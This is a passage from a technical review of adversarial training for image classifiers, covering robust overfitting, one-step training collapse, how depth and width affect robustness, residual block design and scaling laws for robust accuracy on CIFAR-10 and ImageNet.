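The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy becomes less favourable as β grows. Increasing β from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.0 point.

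Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which some trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can move every input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attack. The example depends on the two classes being closer together than the attacker can move an input, so it does not prove that classifiers of photographs must lose accuracy. Photographs of a cat and a truck differ by far more than 8/255.

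### Depth on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille tested the effect of depth most directly. They trained residual networks on ImageNet for 110 epochs, or passes through the training set, using 128 graphics processors for the ResNet-152 baseline. The training attack took 30 PGD steps to push each image toward a randomly chosen wrong class, and could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. They trained the deeper networks only on adversarial images. The test attack had the same pixel limit and also chose its target at random, but took 2,000 steps.

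| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random-target PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Xie and Yuille found that increasing the depth of an adversarially trained network from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas the same increase with ordinary training raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Going from 338 to 638 layers raised robust accuracy by a further 2.1 points, so each doubling of depth added about two points. They concluded that networks such as ResNet-152, although deep by ordinary standards, are still too small to fit adversarial images well.

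Most of the gain came from better classification in general. Of the images that ResNet-152 classified correctly without an attack, it still classified about 68% correctly under attack. For ResNet-638, the share was about 69.5%. If the share had stayed at 68%, the rise in clean accuracy would still have produced about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. Xie and Yuille report a higher clean accuracy for ResNet-638 in their text, 68.7%, and with that figure the share does not rise. This matches what Wu and colleagues found for width.

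The experiment also cannot separate the effect of depth from that of size. Xie and Yuille added blocks without making the network narrower, so the deeper networks had more weights and used more computation.

The robust accuracies look high for such a large budget because random-target attacks are much easier to resist than untargeted ones, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong class. A random target is rarely a class close to the correct one. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured a best accuracy of 37.3% for another adversarially trained ImageNet model under an untargeted PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, a quarter of Xie and Yuille's. The models differed in other ways too, but the 46.7% is clearly not an estimate of accuracy under an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255.

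Xie and Yuille also trained ResNet-152 against attacks with fewer steps. Reducing the steps from 30 to 5 cut the passes per update from 31 to 6, but lowered robust accuracy only from 39.2% to 35.9%. These figures, and those in the next section, come from training without a late adjustment to batch normalisation that raised the ResNet-152 baseline to the 42.2% in the table.

### Clean and adversarial images in one batch

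Early adversarial training gave equal weight to clean images and their adversarial versions. Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 reached only 20.9% robust accuracy this way. Training on adversarial images alone raised this to 39.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.0% to 62.3%. Keeping the clean images and adding a penalty for differences between the clean and adversarial logits gave just 23.0% robust accuracy.

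Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalisation. In the channels they sampled, adversarial images produced larger means and variances than clean images. Averaging over a batch that mixes the two therefore gives statistics that suit neither, and the network still uses them at test time.

Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Xie and Yuille kept the mixture of clean and adversarial images but gave each type its own normalisation layers and shared all the others. With the layers for adversarial images, the network reached 38.3% robust accuracy. With the layers for clean images, it reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images, slightly better than an ordinarily trained network. However, a defender has to choose between the two sets of layers at test time without knowing whether an image is adversarial.

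The second experiment replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from groups of channels within a single image. Mixed training then gave 39.0% robust accuracy and 67.5% clean accuracy. The resulting network was almost as robust as one trained on adversarial images alone, its clean accuracy was 5.2 points higher, and it required no choice at test time.

However, normalisation statistics alone do not make a network robust. When Xie and Yuille retrained only the normalisation layers of an ordinarily trained network on adversarial images, its accuracy under PGD-2000 was 0%. Retraining only the normalisation layers of a robust network on clean images raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%, so the filters it had learned from adversarial images were also useful for clean ones.

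Even without clean images, the variances computed from each batch still differed from the stored ones in some channels by the end of adversarial training, though this was a smaller problem. Using the stored values for the last ten epochs raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%.

The mixing problem disappeared when Xie and Yuille reduced the perturbation budget from 16 levels to 8, and earlier researchers had trained successfully on mixtures with smaller datasets. The problem therefore arises from large perturbations on ImageNet. Xie and Yuille's experiments all used ResNet-152, so they do not show whether it worsens with depth.

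### Robust overfitting

Running ordinary training for longer rarely does much harm to test accuracy, but prolonged adversarial training can substantially lower robust accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy peak at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate. It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the adversarial loss on the training images was still decreasing. They called this robust overfitting. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

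Larger networks do not remove the problem. Rice and colleagues trained wide residual networks of many widths and found a large gap between the best and the final robust accuracy at every width. The best accuracy still improved with width, so a larger network helps if training stops in time. They did not vary depth. Xie and Yuille trained all their networks for the same number of epochs, so if the deeper networks overfitted sooner, the published figures understate the best robustness those networks reached.

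The simplest remedy is early stopping. The defender sets aside some training images, attacks them after each epoch, and keeps the weights with the highest accuracy on the attacked images. With 1,000 images set aside, Rice and colleagues obtained 53.1% robust accuracy on an 18-layer network, almost the same as the best checkpoint's 53.3%. Penalising large weights, masking out parts of images and blending pairs of images all gave lower robust accuracy at the end of training than early stopping did.

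The published advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training came largely from comparing an early TRADES checkpoint with a PGD network trained to the end. When Rice and colleagues also stopped PGD training early and tested both networks with their own, slightly stronger PGD attack, the PGD network reached 56.8% accuracy and the TRADES network 55.0%.

Weight averaging adds to the benefit of early stopping. The training program keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and after each update sets

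w̄ ← τw̄ + (1 − τ)w.

With τ = 0.9995, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods on the same architectures, without extra data, and selected the best checkpoint of each run using held-out images. In their tests, averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.4%. Averaging needed hardly any extra time or memory.

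Robust overfitting is still not fully solved. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and averaging only partly relieve. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) found that training on many generated images mostly removes it.

The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the min-max objective itself. Usually, the attacker maximises the same smooth loss that the defender minimises, but a high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. The thesis instead has the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one. It reports that this eliminates robust overfitting, though elsewhere it says only that the method mitigates it. If the result holds for large networks, defenders could train for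 longer without losing robustness.

### The collapse of one-step training

Replacing PGD with a single FGSM step reduces each update to two pairs of forward and backward passes. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at large budgets did not resist PGD at all. Wong and colleagues showed that a random starting point could prevent this failure. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with a full-size step from the original image gave 0% accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts. Starting from a random point within the budget gave 44.0%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 gave 46.1%. Training took about 12 minutes. Seven-step PGD training with similar speed-ups reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes.

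The remedy was sensitive to step size, and accuracy fell back to 0% at a step of 16/255. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it happens much more suddenly than robust overfitting. The training loss does not reveal it, because the network still resists the one-step attack used in training.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks the collapse in an 18-layer network almost batch by batch. Within 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The one-step attack and PGD perturbed images in similar directions before the collapse but in unrelated directions afterwards, so the one-step attack no longer found harmful perturbations. This gradient masking left the network training on effectively clean images.

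Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its starting value. Minimizing the loss therefore did little to reverse the change. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, which suggested resetting the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value.

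Pan combined this reset with a one-step method that also penalises differences between clean and adversarial logits. The table compares the AutoAttack accuracy of several methods at 8/255, using Pan and Yao's benchmark. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. LIET is the strongest one-step method published before Pan's.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Hours for CIFAR-10 |
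|---|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step | 37.3% | 16.6% | 0.6 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 0.7 |
| One-step with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 1.1 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 1.9 |
| PGD with averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 2.0 |

Plain one-step training scores above zero here because the benchmark selects the best checkpoint. One-step training can now match PGD with averaging using about half the compute, at least for small networks. Pan's method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of the four with them, but four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate. On CIFAR-100 the resets never took effect, so the gain there came from the underlying method. Resets cannot keep plain one-step training from failing, because its average eventually drifts too.

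There are other explanations for the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular answer whenever a trigger appears. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal that label to the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely forgotten features that several classes share, and that a milder form of the same forgetting occurs in robust overfitting. These accounts are compatible with Pan's, since they describe what the network learns or forgets while its weights drift.

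It is unclear whether depth makes the collapse more likely. Pan and Yao used only 18-layer networks, as did Pan. Even at that depth, stability varied with the dataset. One method reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100. A defender who uses one-step training on a much deeper network should therefore check it regularly with a multi-step attack.

### Recovering clean accuracy

Recent work also tries to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether every training image needs a full-strength attack. Using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they identified images that the network classified correctly but that a perturbation of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the budget, could make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robustness and, when the attack strength was suitably chosen, improved clean accuracy,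 but weakening it on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

Their explanation is that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary make the boundary more complicated without teaching the network anything that carries over to new images. Their method therefore uses weaker perturbations for these images and adds a consistency term. It takes two altered versions of an image, a and b, such as different crops, and attacks each to get a′ and b′. The prediction for a blend of the attacked versions should then match the same blend of the clean predictions:

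f(μa′ + (1 − μ)b′) ≈ μf(a) + (1 − μ)f(b),

where μ is the blending weight. Wang and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than 14 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Their deepest network was WRN-28-10. Very deep networks may benefit less, because Xie and Yuille's results show that extra depth already recovers some of the lost clean accuracy.

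## Where to add depth and width

A designer can add blocks or channels to any stage of a residual network, but Xie and Yuille made their ImageNet networks deeper without testing where the extra blocks helped most. Two large grid searches on CIFAR-10 found that most of the blocks should go in the early stages and few in the last. In the better-controlled comparisons, changing only the shape of a network raised robust accuracy by about one to three percentage points. The scores are out of date, because later models trained on far more data have passed 70% on CIFAR-10, but the comparisons between shapes are still useful.

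### Fewer blocks in the last stage

WRN-34-10 has three stages of five blocks, with 160, 320 and 640 channels. A block with c channels has two 3 × 3 convolutions and therefore about 2 × 9 × c² weights, which is 0.46 million per block in the first stage, 1.8 million in the second and 7.4 million in the third. The last stage therefore holds about three quarters of the network's 46 million weights. However, each block needs about the same amount of computation, because a last-stage block has 16 times as many weights as a first-stage block but applies them at a sixteenth as many positions. The second and third stages each halve the height and width of the image's internal representation.

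Huang, Wang and colleagues trained 125 variants of this network on CIFAR-10, giving each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks. They trained with 10-step PGD at 8/255 and tested with 20-step PGD. The best shape, 9-7-1, had a robust accuracy of about 54%, compared with about 52% for the standard 5-5-5, which ranked 45th. The 9-7-1 network has 38 layers instead of 34, but only 22 million weights.

The best of 125 single runs probably did well partly by luck, but the other leading networks had similar shapes. All of the top five had one or three blocks in the last stage, and the top four had seven or nine in the second. Some networks with more than 80 million weights were less robust than some with 20 million, and robust accuracy among the networks with about 20 million weights varied by about 6 points.

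The 9-7-1 network saves memory, but it has 17 blocks instead of 15 and needs about 13% more computation than the standard shape. Narrowing the last stage saves both memory and computation. With five blocks in each stage and width factors of 10, 10 and 4, the network has 17 million weights, needs roughly a quarter less computation and scored 55.0% under PGD-20. A network without the last stage scored 2 points lower than the standard network. Huang, Wang and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of their best depths and widths, but none was more robust than the network with only its last stage narrowed.

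They then doubled all three width factors to 20, 20 and 8. The resulting network, WRN-34-R, has about as many weights as WRN-34-12 but was 2.3 points more robust under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, the advantage shrank to 0.9 points with plain adversarial training and was 1.6 points with TRADES. The same rule made VGG-11 more robust by 0.8 points and DenseNet-121 by 0.2. The published table also lists a network found by automated search, but its AutoAttack scores are identical to those of the modified DenseNet, which looks like a copying error.

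Networks with equal numbers of weights can also differ in how much computation they need. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that WRN-34-R needs twice as much computation as WRN-34-12. They retrained these networks three times each with TRADES, and average AutoAttack accuracy was 53.2% for WRN-34-R and 52.0% for WRN-34-12. WRN-46-14, which has equal stages and needs almost as much computation as WRN-34-R, reached 52.6%. About half of WRN-34-R's advantage therefore disappears when computation is nearly equal. The remaining 0.6 points are well above the variation between runs, which was at most 0.2 points for these networks.

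### Deep and narrow networks

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared depth with width in networks that had the same number of blocks in every stage. They trained each network twice on CIFAR-10, kept the run that did better on held-out images and tested it with a combination of strong attacks, including parts of AutoAttack. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255.

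| Layers | Width factor 10 | Width factor 15 | Width factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% |
| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% |

The fairest comparison of depth and width is between WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20, which each have about 146 million weights and took about five hours to train. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was 0.96 points more robust. With 500,000 extra training images, the difference was 0.66 points. Ten runs of WRN-28-10 varied by ±0.23 points. If larger networks vary as much, two equally good networks would typically differ by about 0.33 points, so the result without extra images is unlikely to be chance. But a few entries in the table are out of order, such as WRN-34-15 scoring below the shallower WRN-28-15, so single comparisons need caution.

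Adding depth also improved robustness with less computation than adding width. Going from 28 to 46 layers multiplies computation by about 1.75, whereas doubling the width multiplies it by four. WRN-46-10 matched WRN-28-20 with less than half the computation when neither used extra images, but was half a point behind when both did.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) extended the range of depths tested to 106 layers. It added 200,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and used a classifier to label them. Networks trained on this larger set fitted even the training images poorly under attack, so deeper ones were tried. Robust accuracy rose from 53.35% at 34 layers to 55.04% at 70 and 56.30% at 106, measured with MultiTargeted, an attack that tries each wrong class in turn and is much stronger than ordinary PGD. The 106-layer network, which Gowal and colleagues identify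 as WRN-106-8, has more than three times as many blocks as a 34-layer one, so the gain may come from size as much as from depth.

Huang, Lu and colleagues varied depth, width and stage together, training more than 1,200 networks. They tested 343 ways of dividing blocks among three stages and 512 ways of dividing width. Across these grids, neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robustness. This seems to contradict the steady gains that Gowal and colleagues found, but the grids included many networks with most of their blocks in the last stage, and those ranked lowest. When every stage grows equally, the early stages also gain blocks. The best networks divided their blocks in a ratio of about 2:2:1 and their width factors in a ratio of 2:2.5:1.

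The next experiment held computation fixed and traded depth for width. If Dᵢ is the number of blocks in stage i and Wᵢ its width factor, the share given to depth is

r = ΣDᵢ / (ΣDᵢ + ΣWᵢ).

Robust accuracy rose until r reached about 0.7 and then fell rapidly. This is the 7:3 ratio of depth to width that Huang, Lu and colleagues recommend. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors that add up to 30, so its r is 0.29. At about the same computation, a network with the 7:3 ratio has 14, 14 and 7 blocks and width factors of 5, 7 and 3. This network, WRN-A1, has 74 layers and about half as many weights as WRN-28-10. Huang, Lu and colleagues report that WRN-A1 was more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many weights and needs eight times as much computation.

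The exact value of 0.7 depends on counting width in multiples of 16, 32 and 64 channels, so it has no deeper meaning. The decline beyond 0.7 fits the mean-field analysis by Kumano and colleagues, in which narrow layers limit how deep a network can be and still be trained adversarially.

### The same rule on ImageNet

The 7:3 rule applies to networks with three stages, while ImageNet networks usually have four. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, therefore defined a ratio that works for any number of stages n:

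width–depth ratio = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ Wᵢ/Dᵢ, summed over every stage except the last.

Here Wᵢ is the actual number of channels in the 3 × 3 convolutions. Peng and colleagues sampled networks with three to six stages and about 26 million weights, trained them on ImageNet with the one-step method of Wong and colleagues, and attacked them with PGD-10. The most robust tenth had ratios between about 7.5 and 13.5, whereas ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32. When the ratio was close to zero, training became unstable and robustness fell, so in this experiment a network could also be too deep and narrow.

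The same formula can be applied to the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Blocks per stage | Width–depth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-20 | 4-4-4 | 120 |
| WRN-28-10 | 4-4-4 | 60 |
| WRN-46-15 | 7-7-7 | 51 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5-5-5 | 48 |
| 9-7-1 variant of WRN-34-10 | 9-7-1 | 32 |
| WRN-106-8 | 17-17-17 | 11 |
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 11 |

In each of the closest comparisons, the network with the lower ratio was more robust: WRN-46-15 beat WRN-28-20, the 9-7-1 variant beat WRN-34-10, and WRN-A1 beat the much larger WRN-70-16, whose ratio is 35. WRN-A1's ratio is also within the range that Peng and colleagues found on a different dataset. But the ratio excludes the last stage, so it cannot explain why narrowing that stage helps.

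On ImageNet, reshaping ResNet-50 from 3-4-6-3 blocks to 5-8-13-1 raised its accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 from 30.6% to 33.9%. The number of weights barely changed, and the standard deviation was at most 0.15 points over three training runs with three evaluations each. Huang, Wang and colleagues had tried a simpler change in almost the same setting, narrowing only the last stage of ResNet-50 and widening the whole network to restore its size. This gained just 0.7 points. Most of the benefit on ImageNet seems to come from making the earlier stages deeper and narrower.

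Two papers from 2026 tested depth on much smaller networks, with mixed results. *Concave Certificates* (2026) adversarially trained networks of two, four and six layers on 1,000 MNIST images, with ten runs for each budget. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with depth or width. But *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) found that attacks on network intrusion detectors succeeded more often as the number of hidden layers rose from one to five. The advice to build deeper networks comes from adversarially trained image classifiers and may not hold for other kinds of model.

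### Designing the residual block

Huang, Lu and colleagues also changed the order of operations inside each block. In the original residual block, normalisation and the ReLU follow each convolution, and the last ReLU comes after the shortcut is added. Pre-activation moves both in front of each convolution, so the shortcut carries its input past the block unchanged. This change substantially improved the robustness of blocks with two 3 × 3 convolutions, the type used in wide residual networks. Standard wide residual networks already use this order, so a defender who starts from one gains nothing further from pre-activation.

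A bottleneck block uses three convolutions: a 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3 × 3 convolution on the reduced set, and another 1 × 1 convolution that restores the original number. This block was better than the two-convolution block in large networks but worse in small ones. The middle convolution can be replaced with an aggregated convolution, which splits the channels into parallel groups, or a hierarchical one, which also splits the channels but passes each group's output to the next, so that later groups combine information from a larger area of the image.

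The last addition is a squeeze-and-excitation module, which rescales channels according to the image. It averages each channel u over all positions, feeds the averages through two small layers and obtains a factor s between 0 and 1 for each channel. The output is s · u. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.6 points, and they suspected that the module suppressed or amplified some channels too strongly. Their residual version adds a shortcut around the module, giving

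u + s · u = (1 + s) · u.

The factor now lies between 1 and 2, so the module can no longer switch a channel off.

The combined effect was measured in pre-activation networks the size of WRN-70-16, trained with TRADES. All had 262 to 270 million weights and needed about 39 billion operations per image.

| Block | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 3 × 3 convolutions | 56.8% | 54.5% | 29.8% |
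| Bottleneck | 57.5% | 55.1% | 32.1% |
| Bottleneck, aggregated | 57.5% | 55.5% | 31.6% |
| With hierarchical convolution added | 59.5% | 56.9% | 33.5% |
| With residual squeeze-and-excitation added | 60.5% | 57.8% | 33.9% |

Hierarchical convolution gave the largest single gain on CIFAR-10, about 2 points under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, Huang, Lu and colleagues credit better blocks with about 3 points and better scaling with about 2.5, but the two together with only a little over 3.5, so the gains overlap.

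Peng and colleagues disagree with Huang, Lu and colleagues about squeeze-and-excitation. They found that the ordinary module, without the extra shortcut, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 2.1 points. They attribute the conflict to the reduction ratio, the factor by which the module's hidden layer is smaller than its input. On CIFAR-10, ratios from 2 to 16 helped and ratios of 32 and 64 hurt. The ratio alone does not explain the conflict, because Huang, Lu and colleagues saw a loss at a ratio of 16, where Peng and colleagues saw a gain of 0.5 points under AutoAttack. Placing the module directly after the 3 × 3 convolution, as Peng and colleagues do, did not remove the loss either. The remaining differences between the two studies are the type of block, the size of the network and the training method.

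Results for the activation function also depend on training. SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, multiplies each value by a number between 0 and 1 that grows smoothly with the value. It gained 3.5 points over ReLU on ImageNet in Peng and colleagues' tests, but only 0.6 on CIFAR-10 in Gowal and colleagues' tests. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that smooth functions rarely beat ReLU under basic adversarial training, but that SiLU helped with longer training and weight averaging. Smooth functions worked well only if weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, was not applied to the scale and shift values in batch normalisation.

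Peng and colleagues also changed ResNet-50's first layers, which shrink the image fourfold in each direction before the first residual block. Delaying part of this shrinking raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points. Widening the first layer from 64 to 96 channels raised it by 1.5 points and added only about 10,000 weights.

### Automated architecture search

A search program can also choose the architecture. It typically selects the operations and connections inside a small cell, and the final network repeats that cell many times. AdvRush, for example, favours cells for which the loss changes smoothly around each input. These searches take a lot of computation because evaluating a candidate may require adversarial training.

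Huang, Lu and colleagues compared three searched architectures with hand-designed networks at about 5 billion operations per image, again averaging three runs under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. RobNet scored 47.5%, RACL 51.4% and AdvRush 52.9%, compared with 51.7% for WRN-28-10. Their own RobustResNet-A1, which combines the new block with the 7:3 rule, reached 54.4% with 19 million weights, while the searched networks had about 33 million. One likely reason is that the searches optimised the cell and left depth and width to the designer. The comparison may also disadvantage the searched networks, because the team resized RACL and AdvRush to match the computation.

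*NERO-Net* (2026), which uses evolutionary search to design robust convolutional networks, raises the broader objection that adversarial training makes it difficult to isolate the architecture's own contribution to robustness. When two networks have the same training, a difference in robustness comes from the architecture, but it may reflect how well each architecture responds to adversarial training. The more robust architecture might not keep its advantage without that training.

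### How the gains change with better training

On ImageNet, a better architecture improves robustness substantially, even under AutoAttack. With full adversarial training, all the changes proposed by Peng and colleagues together raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.0% to 44.1% at 4/255. This network, with 26 million weights, was more robust than an unmodified WRN-101-2 with 127 million, which scored 42.0%.

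On CIFAR-10, the gains are smaller and tend to shrink as training improves. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that RobustResNet-A1 beat WRN-28-10 by 2.8 points under basic training. The lead was 1.9 points with longer training, weight averaging and stronger image augmentation, and 0.9 points with 500,000 extra images. The last two comparisons use other groups' published scores for WRN-28-10, so small differences in training may account for part of the change.

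Peng and colleagues controlled the training method more closely. Their changes improved WRN-28-10 by 3.5 points, both with one million generated images and with plain adversarial training without generated images. For WRN-70-16, the gain was only 1.3 points with one million images and 0.4 points with 50 million, from 70.7% to 71.1%. Peng and colleagues report no repeated runs for this last comparison, and 0.4 points is not much more than the variation Gowal and colleagues measured between runs of a single architecture.

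## How far larger models and more data raise robustness

On CIFAR-10, model size and training data affect robustness much more than a network's shape does. Pan's 18-layer network, which used no extra images, reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The current record is 75.3%, set by a network with roughly thirty times as many weights, trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. But if past trends hold, matching human accuracy this way would take hundreds of millions of times more computation than the record network needed.

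### Why fitting data smoothly takes many parameters

A model with n adjustable parameters can usually fit n training examples, just as n unknowns can usually satisfy n equations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting the examples smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the number of inputs. Their law of robustness applies to any model that fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise level. If the model has p parameters, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

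√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. With p = n, this is √d, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Only when p approaches nd can the constant stay small however large the dataset is.

The law assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as is the case for random points on a high-dimensional sphere.

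The proof starts with one function with Lipschitz constant L and n examples randomly labeled +1 or −1. Isoperimetry keeps the function's values close to their average, so the function can rarely reach both labels, and the probability that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ enough to matter. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

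The bound is close to the best possible, because a function with n(d + 1) parameters can fit the training data smoothly by storing every training image with its label and placing a smooth bump around each. Such a function would be useless on new images.

Bubeck and Sellke also estimated how many parameters the law requires for real datasets, a step they call highly speculative. Because neighbouring pixels are related, they replaced d with a smaller effective dimension. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and an effective dimension of 15 to 150, they estimated one to ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million.

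For ImageNet, their estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than robust ImageNet models have. This assumes 14 million images, the size of the full ImageNet collection, and an effective dimension in the thousands. Using the usual training set of 1.28 million images would lower the estimate about tenfold. One study they cite puts the effective dimension at about 40, which, combined with the smaller training set, would reduce the requirement to some 50 million parameters, only twice the size of ResNet-50. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show that current ImageNet models are too small.

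### From training images to new images

The law concerns robustness on training images, but a defender needs robustness on new ones. Even the best networks are much less robust on new images. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked a leading WRN-70-16 with a strong version of PGD. The network still classified 94.7% of CIFAR-10's training images correctly, but only 73.5% of the test images.

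Bubeck and Sellke left the link between their law and this gap as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a partial connection. Suppose that the labels have noise variance σ² and that a model with Lipschitz constant L fits the training data with a mean squared error of σ² − ε, where ε here is the amount of overfitting. An attacker who can move an input by ρ changes the output by at most Lρ, so the robust training loss is at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)². No model can have an expected loss below σ² on new data. The gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is therefore at least

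σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)².

A smooth model that overfits must have such a gap. The formula does not show how to close it.

From this result, More and colleagues then derived a lower bound on L. Over all Lipschitz functions, the bound grows as n^(1/d), the same rate they attribute to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, n^(1/d) is 1.004 for 50,000 images and 1.006 for 300 million, so the bound hardly changes with the amount of data. For functions with a small loss, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget ρ.

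Neither bound contains the number of parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* concluded that for general data, on the order of n parameters, rather than nd, may be enough for a smooth fit. Theory thus offers a reason small networks might fail, but the evidence that larger ones do better on new images comes from experiments.

### What the scaling experiments found

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, ranging from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and added one million generated images to some of the runs. They then took the best result at each level of computation and fitted the curve

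robust accuracy = C × (operations)^0.01.

With this exponent, ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023, which would raise a network from 60% to 61.4%. Generated images, the choice of training loss and model size were the best predictors of robust accuracy. Once training included generated images, the loss mattered less and model size mattered more.

Their best network reached 60.1%. They also followed a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.6%, but got 59.9% and could not explain why. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their curve predicts from 100 times more computation, so the exponent is only a rough guide.

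Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more data and varied its quality. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from diffusion models and related generators, which turn random noise into a picture over several steps. Fewer steps give worse pictures, so the team varied the number of steps to produce datasets of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match. Their seven datasets had FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. The networks saw almost every image only once, so longer training meant more new data.

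For a network with N weights and D training images, they fitted the loss on attacked test images as

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Image quality enters through the last two terms:

B′ = B(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E(1 + FID)^κ,

where ζ and κ are fitted exponents. Quality can therefore affect both how much the network gains from extra images and where the improvement stops. At an FID of 1.76, the remaining loss is 0.56, and for perfect images it is 0.48.

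Bartoldson and colleagues fitted this formula to four of the datasets, and it accurately predicted the results on two others. It fitted poorly when they included the worst dataset, so they tried a more complicated formula in which poor data causes earlier overfitting. The new formula fitted all seven datasets and gave a remaining loss of 0.52 for perfect images, close to the first estimate.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model. The factor is larger because a convolution reuses each weight at many positions in the image and because every update includes an attack. When the images are good, it is best to use extra computation to increase N and D at about the same rate, but with the worst images, most of it should go into a larger network.

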